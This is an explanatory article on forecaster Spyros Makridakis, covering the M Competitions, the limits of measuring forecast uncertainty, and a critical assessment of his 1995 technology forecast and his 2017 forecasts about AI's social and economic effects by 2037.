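# Spyros Makridakis on the limits of forecasting AI's long-term social effects

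## Who is Spyros Makridakis, and what did he find about the record of forecasters?

Spyros Makridakis (born 1941) is a Greek researcher who has spent most of his career measuring how good forecasts are. He taught for decades at the business school INSEAD in France, helped to found the *Journal of Forecasting* and the *International Journal of Forecasting*, and later became director of the Institute for the Future at the University of Nicosia in Cyprus. He is best known for the M Competitions, a series of contests he began in 1982 to compare forecasting methods on data their users have not seen. From the results, and from other people's studies of doctors, fund managers and political experts, he concluded that most forecasts outside physics and engineering are poor and that people trust them far too much. He made this case for general readers in *Dance with Chance* (2009), which he wrote with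 Robin Hogarth and Anil Gaba. In 2017 he nevertheless published a long-range forecast about artificial intelligence.

### How an M Competition works

The contests grew out of a dispute over a 1979 study in which Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared about two dozen forecasting methods. One of the simplest, exponential smoothing with a seasonal adjustment, was the most accurate. It averages past values and gives the most weight to the latest ones. Averaging the forecasts of several methods also helped. Statisticians often attributed these findings to incompetence, according to *The Benefits of Systematic Forecasting for Organizations* (2020), by Makridakis, Bonnell, Clarke and colleagues. Makridakis responded by assembling 1,001 time series and letting anyone submit forecasts for them.

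A time series is a run of measurements over time, such as a company's monthly sales. The organizers cut each series in two. Participants receive the earlier part, with nothing that would let them work out where it came from, and forecast the rest. The organizers then compare the forecasts with the values they held back. Four of the first five competitions worked this way, as Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023) explain in *The M6 forecasting competition*. (The exception, M2, was a small contest in which forecasters got fresh data and feedback as they went along.)

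Each method also has to be compared with a benchmark, a forecast so simple that any good method or expert should beat it. The simplest benchmark is "no change", which predicts that every future value will equal the latest one. The forecasting horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it covers, so a January forecast of June's sales has a horizon of five months.

The usual score is the average absolute percentage error. If a shop sells 100 coats and the forecast was 90, the miss is 10 coats and the error 10%. The scorer ignores whether the miss was high or low and averages over all series and horizons. Makridakis and Taleb (2009), in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, use a symmetric version, which divides the miss by the midpoint between forecast and outcome. With outcome A and forecast F the error is 100 × |A − F| ÷ ((A + F)/2), or 10.5% for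 the coats. They give these averages for the 4,004 series of the first and third competitions, most of them economic, financial or business data:

| Method | 1 period ahead | 6 periods | 18 periods | Average, 1–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No change" | 11.7% | 18.9% | 24.6% | 17.9% |
| "No change", adjusted for season | 10.2% | 16.9% | 22.1% | 16.0% |
| Single exponential smoothing | 9.3% | 16.1% | 21.1% | 15.0% |
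| Damped exponential smoothing | 8.7% | 15.0% | 19.2% | 13.6% |
| Box–Jenkins | 9.2% | 14.9% | 19.8% | 14.2% |

Damped exponential smoothing follows the recent trend but flattens it as the horizon grows. Its error was 4.3 points lower than that of "no change", a reduction of about a quarter. Nearly half of that gain, 1.9 points, came from accounting for seasonal patterns, such as higher toy sales in December. Smoothing out noise contributed another point, and the damped trend the remaining 1.4. Box–Jenkins, a more statistically sophisticated method that fits a separate model to each series, was slightly less accurate. Smoothing with an undamped trend did considerably worse than the damped version, and Makridakis and Taleb conclude that trends, on average, do not continue uninterrupted.

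So the improvement over the benchmark forecast was real but modest, and errors still grew as forecasts reached further ahead. Damped smoothing missed by 8.7% one period ahead and by 19.2% eighteen periods ahead, which is a year and a half for a monthly series.

### Why fitting the past was not enough

These results were hard to accept because the elaborate methods did describe the past better. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020), in *Forecasting in social settings*, give two reasons why this did not improve their forecasts. One is overfitting. A model with many adjustable parts can fit accidents in the data, such as a strike one March or a single huge order, and then project them forward. The other is that the pattern may change after the data end, and a model that closely captured the old pattern may then do worse than a cruder one.

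How well a model fitted past data turned out to be almost no guide to how well it forecast. *Forecasting and Uncertainty*, a survey by Makridakis and Bakas from about 2015, cites a 1989 study by Makridakis and Winkler. Differences in how well models fitted the past accounted for 4% of the variation in how well they forecast the next three periods. The figure was 1% at five periods and zero from twelve periods on. This is why forecasters withhold some of the data when they test a method.

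### Do human experts do better?

Statistical formulas have generally predicted as well as experts or better, even though experts know things that no data series contains. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed some 20 studies comparing clinicians' judgments of patients with predictions from a statistical rule, and found the rule superior. In 2000 Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies from medicine, mental health, education and training. Makridakis and Taleb report that Grove and colleagues found no systematic exceptions, and that the experts' experience made no difference. Grove and colleagues described the formula as superior or at least materially equal, so many of the comparisons may have been ties.

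Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) similarly examined experts' forecasts in politics and economics. The experts were no more accurate than other well-informed people and were slower to change their minds when the evidence went against them.

Experts also often cannot tell when they are likely to be wrong. Makridakis and Bakas describe a study of 118 American physicians who diagnosed easier and harder cases. The physicians got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their confidence fell only from 7.2 out of 10 to 6.4. Makridakis and Bakas read the second rating as "64% confident", though a rating on a ten-point scale is not quite a probability. A diagnosis is also a judgment about the present, not a forecast. Still, accuracy fell by a factor of nearly ten while confidence fell by about a tenth, which is hard to justify on any reading of the scale.

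Makridakis and Taleb rely most on the example of fund managers, because their records are public and some of them look brilliant. Suppose there are 8,192 funds, and each has an even chance of beating the market in any year by luck alone. About 4,096 funds will have a perfect record after one year and about 2,048 after two. Halving 8,192 13 times gives one, so the expected number of funds with 13 winning years in a row is one. If the funds' luck is independent, the chance that at least one manages it is about 63%. The United States had around 8,500 funds at the time, so luck alone could explain a 13-year streak somewhere in the industry.

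The arithmetic shows only that luck could produce such a record. In the M6 paper, Makridakis and his colleagues acknowledge that Warren Buffett's company consistently beat the American market from 1965 to 2002, although they see no significant difference between the two from 2003 to 2022.

### Forecasters who do show skill

The case against human judgment has weakened since 2009, partly because of Makridakis's own work. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos call the studies that compare people with statistical methods inconclusive. In some, unaided judgment matched the best methods of the first M Competition, and in others it did worse. They report that people add more value when they adjust a statistical forecast or choose between models than when they forecast from scratch.

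Weather forecasters are the clearest success. Makridakis and Bakas credit them with beating the benchmark forecast, "tomorrow will be like today", up to around ten days ahead. The forecasters are also well calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Standard statistical methods are often poorly calibrated. On data from the first and third M Competitions, ranges that should have contained 95% of the outcomes contained as few as 76.8%.

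Unlike economists, meteorologists can check their forecasts every day and correct their mistakes, and their forecasts don't change the weather. But a central bank that forecasts a rise in house prices may raise interest rates in response and so make its own forecast wrong.

The Good Judgment Project is a surprising counterexample, because politics is more like economics than like the weather. Tetlock and his collaborators recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events over the internet and scored them on hundreds of questions. The research arm of the US intelligence agencies funded the project. The best volunteers, called "superforecasters", did about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts with access to classified material. In related work, training people, putting them in teams and grouping the top 2% together improved both accuracy and calibration. Makridakis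 and Bakas, writing in the project's fourth year, wanted other researchers to test the methods before anyone relied on them.

Tetlock thus produced both the gloomy result of 2005 and the hopeful one. The two are compatible because the first study picked people for their expertise and the second picked them for their scored record of accuracy, and those turn out to be rather different groups.

### How the later competitions changed the verdict

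The finding that simple methods forecast best did not hold as a general rule. A hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network won the fourth competition, M4, which ran in 2018 with 100,000 time series. The top 16 methods were on average almost 5% more accurate than a common benchmark forecast. *The Benefits of Systematic Forecasting for Organizations* credits M4 with ending a long "winter chill" against complex methods, but warns that the gains took a huge amount of development and computing time. Most of the pure machine-learning entries were still less accurate than a seasonally adjusted forecast of no change.

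Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos measured the field's progress by running new methods on the data from the first competition. The method that won in 1982 has an average symmetric error of 15.4% on those series, and the M4 runner-up has an error of 14.4%. That is an improvement of one percentage point in 36 years, although the gain looks larger on a different error measure. Calibration improved more, and the same M4 method produced 95% ranges that contained 94.5% of outcomes on the older data.

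Machine learning methods took the top places outright in the M5 competition in 2020. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes the task, which was to forecast daily sales at Walmart for the next 28 days. The data included 42,840 related series, along with prices, promotions and special events. These conditions were close to ideal for machine learning, because a single model could learn from a great many similar series. Even so, only 7.5% of the teams beat the best benchmark forecast, an automatically chosen form of exponential smoothing.

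M6 moved to financial markets and to live forecasting, with twelve four-week rounds starting in March 2022. For each of 100 stocks and funds, teams gave the probability that its return would rank in each fifth of the group, and they also submitted a portfolio. The benchmark forecast gave every fifth a 20% chance. Of 163 teams that took part from the start, 38 beat this forecast over the year, 47 beat a portfolio split equally among all the assets, and 11 did both. Makridakis and colleagues found no clear connection between forecasting well and investing well, and warn that one year is too short to separate skill from luck.

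In forecasting, though, the arithmetic used for the funds weakens their case. Three teams beat the benchmark forecast in all twelve rounds. If each team had an even chance in each round, one in 4,096 would do that by luck, so the expected number among 163 teams is about 0.04. The rounds may not have been fully independent, but three is still a lot. A likely explanation is that these teams could forecast how widely a price would swing, which is easier than forecasting its direction and improves the probabilities without earning anyone much money.

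In 2025 and 2026 the M data are still a standard test, now for "foundation models", large neural networks trained on many series so that they can forecast a new one without further training. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses the M1, M3 and M4 series in this way. Researchers now mostly see M4 as the turning point and machine learning as ahead wherever there is enough data, as *The Complexity Router* (2026) does. But the older finding that simple methods can match or beat complex ones still recurs. *FACTS-MAS* (2026) notes that simple linear models have matched or beaten several of the newer neural designs, and Samartzis (2025), in *Predicting the relative performance among financial assets*, found that simple machine learning beat deep learning on the M6 task. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) addresses a newer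 concern, leakage. The older M series have been public for years, and a model that was trained on them is no longer forecasting unseen data.

### Months and years, not decades

All of these tests cover short horizons. M5 covered 28 days, M6 four weeks at a time, and the yearly series in the other competitions only a few years. Any question the Good Judgment Project scored by its fourth year had a horizon of less than four years. Errors roughly doubled between forecasts one period ahead and eighteen periods ahead, but nobody can extend that curve to thirty years, because there are no withheld outcomes to check it against. Decades of social change also do not come in thousands of comparable series.

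For long horizons, Makridakis and his co-authors therefore fall back on examples. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos point out that technological forecasters failed to foresee the computer, the internet and the mobile phone, even a few decades before they arrived. These are large misses, but they were picked out afterwards, without counting the long-range forecasts that came true or checking how well a forecast of "no change" would have done over the same decades.

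## Why does he think the uncertainty of a forecast often cannot be measured?

An inaccurate forecast can still be useful if it comes with a reliable range. A shop that expects to sell 100 coats, give or take 20, can order 120 and be fairly sure of not running out. Makridakis argues that for many social and economic questions, nobody can work out such a range. Forecasters usually estimate it from past errors, which he thinks are often a bad guide to future ones.

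### Subways and coconuts

Makridakis, Hogarth and Gaba distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in *Dance with Chance* and in a companion article, *Forecasting and uncertainty in the economic and business world* (2009). Subway uncertainty is everyday variation that we can measure from past data. A commuter who times her subway ride for a few months may learn that it nearly always takes 25 to 35 minutes, and she can plan for that. Coconut uncertainty concerns rare, surprising events whose chances past data do not show, such as a coconut landing on the head of a tourist who has spent many safe afternoons under palm trees.

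Taleb's better-known term, "black swan", means an unexpected event with very large consequences, good or bad. The 2008 financial crisis was a recent example when Makridakis, Hogarth and Gaba published *Ending the Illusion of Control*, a short manifesto, in May 2009. The manifesto traces the International Monetary Fund's forecasts through the crisis. In April 2008 the Fund expected the world economy to grow by 3.7% that year and by about as much in 2009. By January 2009 it had cut the 2009 figure to 0.5%, and by March the forecast was negative for the first time since the 1940s. Nothing similar had appeared in decades of ordinary forecasting errors.

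The "illusion of control" in the manifesto's title comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who in 1975 described people's tendency to expect more success than the odds warrant. In one of her experiments, people who had picked their own lottery ticket wanted several times as much money for it as people who had been given one. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos apply the idea to forecasting, arguing that people calm their fear of the unknown by believing that predicting the future lets them control it.

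Makridakis, Hogarth and Gaba say managers face a dilemma. If they accept the limits of forecasting, they can no longer tell whether their decisions are correct, but if they deny those limits, they will run into surprises.

### Thin tails and fat tails

Makridakis and Taleb use ten flips of a fair coin to illustrate measurable uncertainty. The best forecast is five heads. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences, 252 have exactly five heads, so the forecast is exactly right with probability 0.246. The same counting gives the probability of every possible miss, such as 1 in 1,024 for either ten heads or none.

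This works because the flips are independent and the chance of heads never changes. Under those conditions the errors come close to a normal distribution, or bell curve. The standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, measures the curve's width. About 68% of outcomes lie within one standard deviation of the average and 99.7% within three. Beyond that, the ends of the curve, called its tails, shrink very fast. With such thin tails, very large errors are so rare that a forecaster can ignore them. For the ten coins, one standard deviation is about 1.6 heads, so no result can be four standard deviations from the forecast.

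The Dow Jones index of leading American shares is very different. Makridakis and Taleb took the 29,339 trading days from 1900 to 2007 and forecast "no change" for each, so the error is the day's percentage change. On 184 days the change was more than four standard deviations from the average. A normal curve would give about two such days (a chance of 0.0000633 a day), though they write that it would give none, so the actual number was nearly a hundred times as high. The 15 largest rises and 15 largest falls were between 6.4 and 21.2 standard deviations from the average.

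Fat tails mean that very large errors are common enough to dominate the total harm or gain. Makridakis and Taleb point out that the number of extreme days matters less than how much those days contribute to the total. They use kurtosis, a statistic that raises each deviation to the fourth power so that extremes count most. The five largest daily changes account for 38% of the Dow's kurtosis over the period studied, compared with 3.6% for temperatures in Paris. Physical limits restrict how much temperatures can change, but they don't stop a share price from doubling, and investors overreact to news. Citigroup's shares lost 34.7% between 9 and 17 September 2008 and gained 42.7% over the next two days, although the standard deviation of their daily changes was only 2.3%.

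Fat tails alone do not make uncertainty unmeasurable, though. Many fat-tailed distributions have a finite variance (the square of the standard deviation), and even one with infinite variance has some range that contains 95% of its outcomes. Makridakis and Bakas therefore go too far when they write that fat-tailed errors have infinite variance and that this rules out confidence intervals, the ranges that should contain a stated share of outcomes. Their own survey includes counterexamples. Earthquakes have fat tails, yet the world averages about 1,319 a year of magnitude 5 to 5.9, 134 of magnitude 6 to 6.9, 15 of magnitude 7 to 7.9 and one of 8 or more. Hydrologists estimate the size of a hundred-year flood with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that focuses on the largest values.

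### Why past errors mislead

One of the three reasons Makridakis and Taleb give is that errors depend on each other and their spread changes. The standard deviation of the Dow's daily changes was 1.85% in the 1930s and 0.65% in the 1960s. Large changes also cluster. Between 15 September and 1 December 2008, 52.7% of daily changes were more than three standard deviations from the average. If errors were independent and normally distributed, this would happen on about one day in 370. The average also drifts. By their figures, $10,000 invested in the Dow at the start of 1930 became $10,334 by the end of the decade, while the same sum invested at the start of 1990 became $44,307.

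The changing spread explains part of the fat tails. On its worst day, 19 October 1987, the Dow fell by 22.6%. If that was the fall of 21.2 standard deviations, four standard deviations is about 4.3%. In a decade as turbulent as the 1930s, even a normal curve would produce at least fifty changes that large. A forecaster who knew what sort of decade was coming could allow for this, but calm years give little warning of turbulent ones.

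Uncertainty also often cannot be measured because some events have no precedent. The deadliest earlier tsunami that Makridakis and Bakas list killed 60,000 people at Lisbon in 1755, but the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed 230,000. Japan's 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0, while the country's previous largest, in 1707, had a magnitude of 8.6. A forecast range that stopped at the worst event on record would have been too narrow both times. Pleasant surprises are just as hard to foresee. Facebook turned Jan Koum down for a job in 2007 and later bought his company, WhatsApp, in a deal that earned him more than $8.5 billion.

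The last reason is that nobody can observe a probability. An economist can't inspect the source of the data as a gambler can inspect a coin, and has to guess the distribution from a single run of history. The Dow's daily changes were close to normal in the 1970s, with a kurtosis of 1.89, but in the 1980s, which included the 1987 crash, the kurtosis was 68.84. An analyst in 1979 with ten years of data, more than 2,500 observations, would have chosen the wrong distribution for the next decade, and most economic series have a few hundred observations at best. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos add that standard methods calculate forecast ranges as though the chosen model were correct and its parameters exact, which makes the ranges too narrow.

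People also react to forecasts, as central banks do, and to the policies that follow from them. Makridakis and Bakas quote the economist Robert Lucas, who made a broader version of this point in 1976. An economic model describes how people behave under current policy, but a new policy changes their behavior and therefore the relationships the model depends on.

These are strong reasons to distrust an untested range, but they don't show that ranges can't be tested. When forecasts are frequent and cover short periods, a forecaster can count how many outcomes fall inside the ranges and adjust the ranges accordingly, which is how one M4 method came so close to 95%. Forecasters can't do this for forecasts that reach decades ahead.

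### From known knowns to black swans

Makridakis and Bakas sort forecasting situations into four groups, extending a phrase used by Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defense secretary. The table below combines their groups with examples from a later version by Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos. The original table has a response only for unknown unknowns. The other responses come from elsewhere in the two papers.

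| Situation | Example | Uncertainty | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Sales of beer or toothbrushes in normal times | Thin-tailed and measurable | Confidence intervals, spare stock |
| Unknown knowns | Dangers that people know about but refuse to believe | Large, usually underestimated | Contrary evidence, a devil's advocate |
| Known unknowns | Recessions, many earthquakes and floods | Fat-tailed, hard to measure | Insurance, building codes, cash reserves |
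| Unknown unknowns | Black swans, such as a total collapse of world trade | Unmeasurable | Antifragile strategies |

"Antifragile" is Taleb's word for things that gain from shocks. Venture capitalists come close, because they admit that they can't pick the winners and spread their money over many start-ups. They can lose no more than their stake in each, and one huge success can pay for all the failures. Makridakis and his co-authors also use the word for buffers such as spare cash, which limit the damage from a shock but produce no gain.

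Makridakis and Bakas use the investment bank Lehman Brothers to show how quickly a situation can move from one group to another. By their account, the bank operated among the known knowns for more than 150 years, and in 2007 it reported record profits of over $4 billion. The American housing market then declined. The bank's managers increased its borrowing even though they knew that heavy borrowing is dangerous in a downturn. In August 2008 they refused an offer of $18 a share, and on 15 September the bank went bankrupt. Makridakis and Bakas call this a black swan that nobody could have predicted. That is hard to reconcile with their own figures, since the share price had fallen from $86 to $12 by mid-July and investors evidently thought failure quite possible.

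The example also shows a weakness in the scheme. A confidence interval based on calm years is valid only while conditions stay calm, and the table doesn't help forecasters judge how long that will be. In hindsight, it is much easier to tell which group Lehman belonged to.

Makridakis has also changed his mind about how common unmeasurable uncertainty is. In 2009 he and Taleb wrote that uncertainty cannot be assessed in "the great majority of real life situations". Six years later he and Bakas placed the great majority of forecasting situations among the known knowns. The two claims contradict each other as counts, and the later one is more believable because most forecasts are routine, like a forecast of next month's beer sales. The exceptions still matter because they can do most of the harm.

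### Preparing instead of predicting

In their manifesto, Makridakis and colleagues recommend "three A's": *accepting* that the uncertainty exists, *assessing* it from past data and alternative scenarios, and then *augmenting* the estimate, because models and people both tend to make their ranges too narrow.

They don't give a rule for how much to widen the ranges. When similar forecasts are made repeatedly, past results can be used to calculate it. In the M data, the "95%" ranges caught only 76.8% of outcomes, so if the errors were roughly normal, the ranges needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. A one-off forecast has no such results to calculate from, so any widening is a judgment.

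Beyond the three A's, Makridakis and colleagues advise preparing for several possible futures instead of planning for the most likely one. A homeowner buys fire insurance without predicting a fire, and a bank holds reserves against bad debts without knowing who will default. They ask why governments and firms don't build similar reserves for recessions. In earthquake zones, preparation means strict building codes and regular drills.

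The insurance comparison is a little misleading because insurers can measure their uncertainty. Nobody knows whose house will burn, but insurers know roughly how many houses burn each year, so they can price a policy. The rate of financial crises is much harder to estimate.

Preparation also costs money, since stronger buildings are more expensive and idle cash earns little. Makridakis and Bakas therefore want decision makers to compare the expected costs and benefits. But a builder choosing between protection against magnitude 8 and magnitude 9 needs some idea of how likely each is, and Makridakis argues that this may be unknown. Makridakis and Taleb suggest looking at the size and consequences of a possible error. This works well when protection is cheap or the loss would be ruinous, but in the cases between, decision makers still need a rough probability.

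### Does the limit on weather forecasts apply to climate?

Makridakis and Bakas take the argument too far when they apply it to climate. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz suggested that chaos in the atmosphere makes accurate weather forecasts impossible beyond two to three weeks. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow until they make the forecast useless. Makridakis and Bakas say that this limit "raises serious questions" about long-term climate predictions and about claims of global warming.

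A climate projection, however, is a forecast of averages, and a forecaster can often predict an average without predicting the details. Nobody can reliably predict the next flip of a fair coin, but the share of heads in 10,000 flips will be within one percentage point of 50% about 95% of the time. If someone swaps in a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, each flip is still nearly as hard to predict, but anyone who knows of the swap can predict that the average will move to about 55%. Greenhouse gases similarly change how much heat the planet retains, which shifts the average temperature whatever the weather does on a particular day.

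Makridakis and Taleb forecast a temperature of 3.945°C for Paris on 1 January 2013, the average for that date over 108 years. The forecast is sensible even though it reaches years past Lorenz's limit on weather prediction and would have missed by as much as 13 degrees on some past New Year's Days. In an article for MIT Sloan Management Review, *Why Forecasts Fail. What to Do Instead*, Makridakis, Hogarth and Gaba warn that "statistical regularity does not imply predictability". Earthquakes, for example, show statistical regularity, but individual ones cannot be predicted. It would also be a mistake to conclude that there is no regularity because individual earthquakes are unpredictable.

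Averages are predictable only if the underlying process stays the same or changes for reasons the forecaster understands. Future emissions depend on politics and technology, so climate scientists make separate projections for different emission paths. The climate can also change abruptly. Makridakis and Bakas cite a 2002 report for the US National Research Council that found past changes of up to 16°C in some places, sometimes within decades. The possibility of such changes makes the projections less certain, but it is not a reason to expect temperatures to stay the same.

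That expectation has since been tested. In a paper for the 2009 special section edited by Makridakis and Taleb, Green, Armstrong and Soon proposed "no change" as the benchmark forecast for global temperature. According to Makridakis and Taleb's summary, the benchmark's errors from 1992 to 2008 were practically indistinguishable from those of the UN climate panel's projected rise of 0.03°C a year. Green and his co-authors argued that even a perfect forecast would hardly help policymakers more than this benchmark.

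In NASA's global record, the average temperature for 2015–2024 was about 0.4°C higher than for 1999–2008. Those two decades are 16 years apart, so the projected rise of 0.03°C a year implied 0.48°C. The projection missed by less than 0.1°C, while the "no change" forecast missed the whole rise. The two forecasts had looked equally good in 2008 because year-to-year swings still hid much of the trend. In this case, a longer horizon made it easier to tell a good forecast from a poor one.

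Makridakis and Taleb wanted people to justify protecting the environment on grounds other than accurate temperature forecasts. Makridakis and Bakas quote Taleb's view that the burden of evidence falls on those who disturb natural systems.

### Steadier in the long run

Makridakis reports that stock markets are steadier over the long run than over the medium run. He and Bakas put the American market's growth since 1800 at more than 6.5% a year after inflation. Over a decade or so the swings are enormous, and the NASDAQ index took about 15 years to regain its peak of March 2000. Uncertainty about the growth rate can therefore shrink over longer horizons, even though forecast errors in the M Competitions grew as the horizon lengthened.

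The long-run average is still less certain than it looks. Makridakis and Bakas give growth rates for other countries ranging from 1.8% a year in Belgium to 7.4% in Australia. Over a century, an investment would grow to about 6 times its original value at the first rate and about 1,260 times at the second. Japan's main index rose for three decades to nearly 40,000 at the end of 1989, fell to around 8,000 by 2003 and did not regain its peak until 2024.

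Timing is even harder to predict. In 1999 the book *Dow 36,000* suggested early 2005 as a sensible date for the Dow to reach 36,000. In March 2009 the index stood near 6,547, and Makridakis, Hogarth and Gaba wrote that it might reach 36,000 given enough time, but that nobody could predict when. The Dow reached that level in November 2021.

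## What did he forecast for AI, and how did his earlier forecast turn out?

In 1995, Makridakis forecast how computers and communications would affect society and business by 2015. In 2017, he evaluated that forecast and made another about AI in 2037.

### The 1995 forecast

In *The Forthcoming Information Revolution*, Makridakis (1995) matched the inventions of the industrial revolution with those of the computer age and concluded that by about 2015 computers would reach the stage that industrial machinery had reached in 1995. He gives more of the reasoning in *Forecasting* (1995), a working paper. Thomas Newcomen built a workable steam engine in 1707, but Henry Ford's affordable car came two centuries later. Factories needed about 90 years to get large productivity gains from electricity. Computers were only half a century old, and people still used them mainly to do old tasks faster, so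 Makridakis expected the big changes to come later.

He also explains why a forecast needs a date. Around 1260 Roger Bacon predicted flying machines and wagons that would move without animals. Bacon was right, but Makridakis sees little value in such forecasts because nobody could have planned around them. He writes that people underestimate an invention when it is new and expect too much too soon once it starts to spread. One of his examples of excessive optimism is the forecast that robots would do all repetitive and routine tasks by 2000.

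Some of the working paper's forecasts are numerical and so easy to check. Makridakis expected China and India to have a combined 2.7 billion people by 2015, and they did. His table put world population in 2015 at 45% above its 1990 level, or about 7.7 billion, and the actual figure was about 7.4 billion. Population is relatively easy to forecast, though, because it changes slowly and most of the people who would be alive in 2015 had already been born.

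### Hits and misses

In *The forthcoming Artificial Intelligence (AI) revolution*, Makridakis (2017) reviewed his 1995 forecasts and judged many of them correct. As he had predicted, people use computers to shop, bank, make video calls, book travel, watch films and look for medical advice, and they can do so wirelessly from almost anywhere. He had also foreseen the decline of the large industrial firm and of factory employment. By his figures, manufacturing's share of American workers fell from 17% in 1995 to 14% in 2014.

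His list of misses is shorter but includes most of what people now associate with the period. He did not foresee the Internet's reach or the rise of search engines, social networks, cloud storage and smartphones. In 1995 he did not foresee that a phone costing less than €500 would match a supercomputer of that time.

Makridakis got the direction of change right but missed the inventions and firms that mattered most, so his forecast would have been useful to some people and not to others. A shopkeeper who believed it would have prepared for online competition. A newspaper publisher would have expected readers to move to screens, but would not have expected search engines and social networks to take the advertising. An investor would have learned nothing about Amazon, which was a year old, or about Google and Facebook, which did not exist.

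Makridakis judged his own forecasts, and did so unevenly. He was probably too hard on himself about the Internet, since the summary of the 1995 article says that people would buy goods from anywhere in the world through "computer networks like Internet". He was too generous in counting as correct his claim that by 2015 there would be "little need" for people to do repetitive manual or mental tasks. In the same 2017 paper, he worries that machines might replace millions of truck drivers, taxi drivers and fast-food cashiers. He also cites a McKinsey study that estimated that machines could take over 69% of data processing and 78% of predictable physical work, so people must still have been doing that work in 2016. His claim was also close to the robot forecast that he had called too optimistic, except that its date was fifteen years later.

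Other correct forecasts were too easy to get right. Manufacturing's share of employment had been falling since the 1950s, so a benchmark forecast that the trend would continue would also have been correct. As evidence for his telework forecast, his 2017 table gives the share of American employees who worked from home at least part of the time in 2015. That share is 23% in an earlier version of the paper and 37% in the published one. Either figure would confirm the forecast, because he never said how much telework he expected.

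### What is "probably" worth?

Forecasters who want to avoid this problem state a probability and score it with a formula. The usual formula is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

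Makridakis instead uses the word "probably" for most of his AI forecasts, which could mean anything from slightly better than even to nearly certain:

| What "probably" might mean | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0.003 | 0.90 |

If the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who meant 95% deserves three times the penalty of one who meant 55%. A grader can't determine from the word alone which penalty to apply.

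Even with probabilities attached, a handful of forecasts would be little evidence of skill. Someone whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time will average a Brier score of 0.21, while someone who always says 50% will score 0.25. Luck can easily hide such a small difference until the forecaster has made many forecasts.

The event being forecast also needs a clear definition. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) revisits a prediction its writer made in January, that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of AI proofs the prediction seemed to have failed, but on a closer look the result was more ambiguous. "Machines reach human intelligence" is a much vaguer event than the publication of a paper.

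### The forecasts for 2037

That phrase comes from the 2017 paper's main table, where Makridakis dates it "203?". For the 2020s he lists the widespread use of computer translation, self-driving cars and deep learning, a method in which large neural networks learn from examples. In the text he writes that computers and robots will "probably achieve, or come close to, human intelligence" within twenty years. He expects that AI's effects by 2037 will probably be greater than those of the industrial and digital revolutions combined. He doesn't say how he would measure intelligence or impact, and "come close to" could describe many outcomes.

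Makridakis learned from his 1995 forecast not to extrapolate in a straight line, which he thinks made it short-sighted. If a computer's speed doubles every two years, it will be 32 times as fast after ten years. A forecaster who expected it to keep gaining the same amount as in the first two years would predict only six times. Makridakis adds that inventions now reach the market sooner. He counts more than 200 years from the steam engine to the affordable car, but only ten from the first handheld mobile call to a phone that people could buy. The comparison is loose, because the first interval runs between two different inventions and the second follows a single one.

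The warning protects only against underestimating growth. In 1995 Makridakis had also described a case of overestimating it. In 1984 the chairman of IBM forecast that the company's sales would double from $50 billion to $100 billion by 1990. This was a cautious forecast, since extending IBM's past growth curve gave $110 billion. The company hired more than 100,000 people to prepare. Ten years later its sales were $64 billion, and it had lost more than $13 billion in four years. In the M Competitions, methods that damped trends, flattening them over time, also forecast more accurately than methods that didn't. Those short-range tests don't show that AI progress will flatten, but a forecaster needs some reason to think that AI's curve will keep steepening, and the 1995 misses don't provide one.

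Makridakis gives two reasons why AI's effects on firms and work are much harder to predict than those of the industrial revolution. First, the effects depend on how quickly AI can take over mental tasks, which nobody knows. Second, programs will eventually write new programs by themselves, which would speed up technological change. The second reason is more serious for a forecaster because, if each generation of software helps to build the next, a small error about the early pace of change grows into a large error about the later pace.

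### Firms, jobs and inequality

He is much more careful about companies. He writes that nobody can accurately predict the leading firms of 2037, just as nobody in 1995 could have picked the winners of 2016. His examples are Apple, Google, Amazon and Facebook, which were together worth almost $1.9 trillion in late 2016. In 1995, two of them did not exist and Apple was in serious financial trouble.

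He then looks for what the four had in common. They had innovated, used the Internet well, hired talented people and bought promising start-ups, and he suggests that these qualities may still matter in 2037. This is odd, because he had attacked that method in 1995. The bestseller *In Search of Excellence* (1982) had drawn lessons from 36 outstanding American companies. Makridakis checked the 33 for which he had data and found that a decade after the book came out, a third of them had losses or almost no earnings. He concluded that the traits of past winners are a poor guide to future ones. In 2017, though, he says openly that he is extrapolating.

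Makridakis thinks history is fairly encouraging about jobs, since technology seems to have created more than it destroyed, although unemployment may be higher for a period before the new jobs appear. He expects people with higher incomes to hire personal trainers, coaches, nutritionists and private teachers, and says that these and similar jobs will make up for those lost. But he also names unemployment and inequality among the main dangers of AI, and later calls both "debatable", so his statements together are consistent with almost any unemployment rate in 2037.

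He is firmer about inequality when he discusses poor countries. He expects that once robots are as cheap as unskilled labor, firms will have no reason to put factories in low-wage countries, which will also struggle to pay for their own AI. For rich countries, he reports the fear that automation will remove middle-paid jobs and add low-paid and high-paid ones. He says governments must respond, for example with a guaranteed minimum income or higher taxes on the very rich.

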